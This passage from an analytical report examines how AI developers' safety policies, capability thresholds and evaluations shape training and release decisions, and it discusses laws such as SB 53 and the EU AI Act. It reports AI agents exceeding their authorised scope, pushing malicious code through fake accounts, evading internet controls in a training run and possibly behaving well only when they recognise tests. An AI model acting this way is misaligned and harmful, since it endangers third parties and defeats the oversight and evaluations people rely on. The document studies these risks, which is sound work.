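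Other tests rank the same models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra also reports that it took far fewer destructive or unauthorised actions than Sol in simulated office work. OpenAI was testing its own product, but Astra could have improved in these settings and still behave worse in others. The Decoder reports that AISI also found no clear increase in cheating among more capable models, and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models.

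Some newer models have also behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models were trained better or are better at recognising tests. If better training is the cause, a developer can make models less prone to act outside their instructions even as they become more capable. If the models have only become better at recognising tests, their good results are weak evidence of how they will act outside tests.

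The evidence so far therefore supports a real propensity in some models, which differs a great deal with the model and the setting. It does not establish that every more skilled model will have more of it. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide the matter:

- Testers could report attempts separately from successes, for weak and strong models in the same environment. A tendency that grows with skill should appear as a rising rate of attempts.
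- They could give one model solvable tasks and explicit limits, then vary these one at a time. If nearly all the overreach disappeared under good conditions, the setups would be mainly to blame.
- Developers could compare versions of a model from different stages of its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause.
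- Developers could search the records of ordinary use, where agents have less reason to suspect a test and the normal safeguards are on.

Anthropic has shown that large searches are feasible. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A similar search of customers' coding sessions would need strict privacy protections. It would also have to count failed attempts as well as damage, because a weak agent's failed attempt may be the only early sign of what a stronger successor would complete.

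## How test results enter safety decisions

Developers have to decide whether to train or release a model before most of this evidence exists. The large developers have written safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also contain conditions for halting development.

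### Ruling a danger out

Nobody can safely test whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so assessors use easier tasks as proxies. These proxies are most informative when a model fails them. For example, an agent has to read unfamiliar code and debug its own tools to take over a defended network, and Claude 2, which resolved 2% of SWE-bench in 2023, could hardly have done that. A high score does not prove that a model could take over such a network, because an attack also takes skills that the proxy leaves out, so assessors then need a harder test.

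Some invented numbers show how saturation destroys this method. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that 99% of the dangerous models pass an easy coding test. How much the test reveals then depends on how many of the harmless models pass it too:

| | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
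| Saturated test | 95% | 2% | 10% |

When the test is new, most models fail it, and a fail lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.1%. Once the test is saturated, about 95% of models pass, and a pass leaves the estimate at 10%.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its full ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its threshold tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. Models also improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the danger level. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the buffer should be.

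Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model could keep its existing safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

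When a developer no longer claims that its model is unable to do harm, it argues for safety on the grounds that the model is unlikely to try or that controls would stop it. This is harder to establish, because agents that behave well in one setting can behave badly in another.

### Where the three policies draw the line

The definitions below paraphrase OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since July 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). A zero-day exploit attacks a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

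| Threshold | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
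| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

None of these definitions includes a benchmark score. Coding results are one input among several, and the company decides how much weight to give them. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments in its ruling on GPT-6 Astra.

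Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations before a model reaches one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields. Assessors first estimate the risk without safeguards, then the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

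The safeguards that a rating triggers also differ. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in hacking requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before a model with a critical capability goes on general release.

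Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, it recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with full access could get little help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

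Surprisingly, Anthropic has no hacking threshold, even though Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploits was a main reason for its restricted release. Companies can evidently act without a threshold, but then outsiders have no written standard for judging the decision.

### OpenAI's rulings on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a release as High in hacking capability. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with it), OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. This is the cautious response when a test can no longer rule out a danger. Its main drawback is that the safeguards block some customers' legitimate security work.

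OpenAI also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the evaluations were preliminary and that OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI nevertheless responded to both events with one set of measures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. The company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The run restarted on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its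 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in hacking. The rollout began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. OpenAI went from its first High rating to its first Critical one in about seven months. It had to decide what a Critical rating required when it already had a model that might deserve one, a situation that setting thresholds in advance is meant to prevent.

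Agents' behaviour prompted the next restrictions. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet controls and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

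The Critical rating was for Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI released the model with restrictions. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was how the model tended to behave. Filters can stop most users from using a model's hacking ability, but they give less protection when the model itself goes beyond what it is allowed to do.

### Anthropic's ruling on its own acceleration

Anthropic's research threshold concerns the pace of progress across models, so no single test can show whether it has been reached. The policy defines a doubled pace as two years' normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year (a factor of 3 from chips times a factor of 3 from better algorithms), it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 at a doubled pace.

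The pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace the company has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on chips. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in the company's models.

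In July Anthropic also clarified that a constant overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI was making that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason is that such a pace might continue without accelerating. But under this rule, a company whose other sources of progress were declining could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

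Anthropic's position changed several times between August and November 2026. The table draws mainly on Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, who compared the documents:

| Document | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Risk report, August | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling |
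| Share prospectus, 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| First amendment, 2 November | The company has missed such an acceleration before, and may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | This model is not considered to have met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| Second amendment, 10 November | The company has met the threshold |

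The figure of 1.5 for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi's account of the card and is at the lower end of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes the threshold of 2, the data could not clearly show whether Anthropic was above or below it, and Anthropic's September ruling depended on judgement.

Outside reviewers were also unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the organisation's broader study in November that the threshold had been crossed.

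Anthropic based its ruling of 10 November on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". The ruling is therefore compatible with the Mythos 5.2 card, which covers one existing model. A forecast can give earlier warning than a benchmark trend, because by the time scores rise faster, the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and that the material it withheld from METR's published assessment includes such forecasts.

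The ruling appeared in a filing for Anthropic's share sale. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The Financial Times had reported by 19 November that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October the company had already finished one of the planned safeguards, an automated system for finding ways around its filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. That comparison covered filters against biological weapons, so it is not evidence about hacking.

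Anthropic took larger steps on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes Dario Amodei's announcement, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. He said it was meant to improve security and alignment, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

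Another new rule directly addresses the feedback loop in AI research. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic must wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. The pause gives people some time to study the model before it helps build the next one.

### What the law requires

Company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The laws require developers to assess severe risks but do not set a minimum score on any coding benchmark.

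The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. Providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess risks including offensive hacking and loss of control. They must elicit a model's abilities about as well as realistic attackers could, which guards against low scores caused by a weak harness. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

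California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

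SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company write them. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its framework for complying with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only internally. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's legal commitments are weakest inside the company, where automated research takes place.

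### Objections to self-assessment

Many critics object that developers judge the safety of their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the company's case depends heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new early-warning levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. These companies earn money by releasing models, so their errors are likely to favour release.

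METR, an outside reviewer, had access to staff and to unreleased models' scores, and it concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

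Anthropic's policy also requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November it decided that it had met the threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 had not, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to any model now in use. The trust can request a review even when the policy does not require one, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

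Embedded evaluators would have more continuous access. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that they have begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to match the commitment. They could see early signs that would not appear in a published risk report, such as agents breaking out of OpenAI's test environments weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To be an effective check, they would also need to be free to publish what they find.

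The thresholds are also vague enough that two honest assessors could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" well defended or an acceleration is "substantial". Anthropic concedes that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the history of coding benchmarks supports this. A company that had promised in 2024 to act at 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have tied its safeguards to a test with faulty tasks and leaked answers. Flexible wording avoids this problem, but it also lets a company reinterpret a threshold just when crossing it would be expensive. Publishing its evidence and reasoning before a release would limit that freedom without committing the company to a fixed score.

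Critics also point out that companies have loosened their policies. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks because it did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this reason unconvincing. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that unconditional promise.

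In its defence, Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition is likely to hold often. Amodei himself describes the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, and a company seldom has strong evidence about all its rivals' safeguards.

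The November 2026 delay supports Anthropic's claim that it will sometimes slow down voluntarily. Amodei also cites the delayed release of Mythos and the company's support for SB 53 as decisions that involved a sacrifice. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* goes further, objecting that a safety-minded company that races to the front also makes its rivals race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leader has more power to spread good practices.

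Amodei now wants Congress to make several of these practices compulsory, including risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successor. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that this would give officials too much power and favour established companies that can afford the lawyers. Unlike a threshold based on test scores, a fixed wait still works when every benchmark is saturated, although somebody would have to decide which models are advanced enough to require it.
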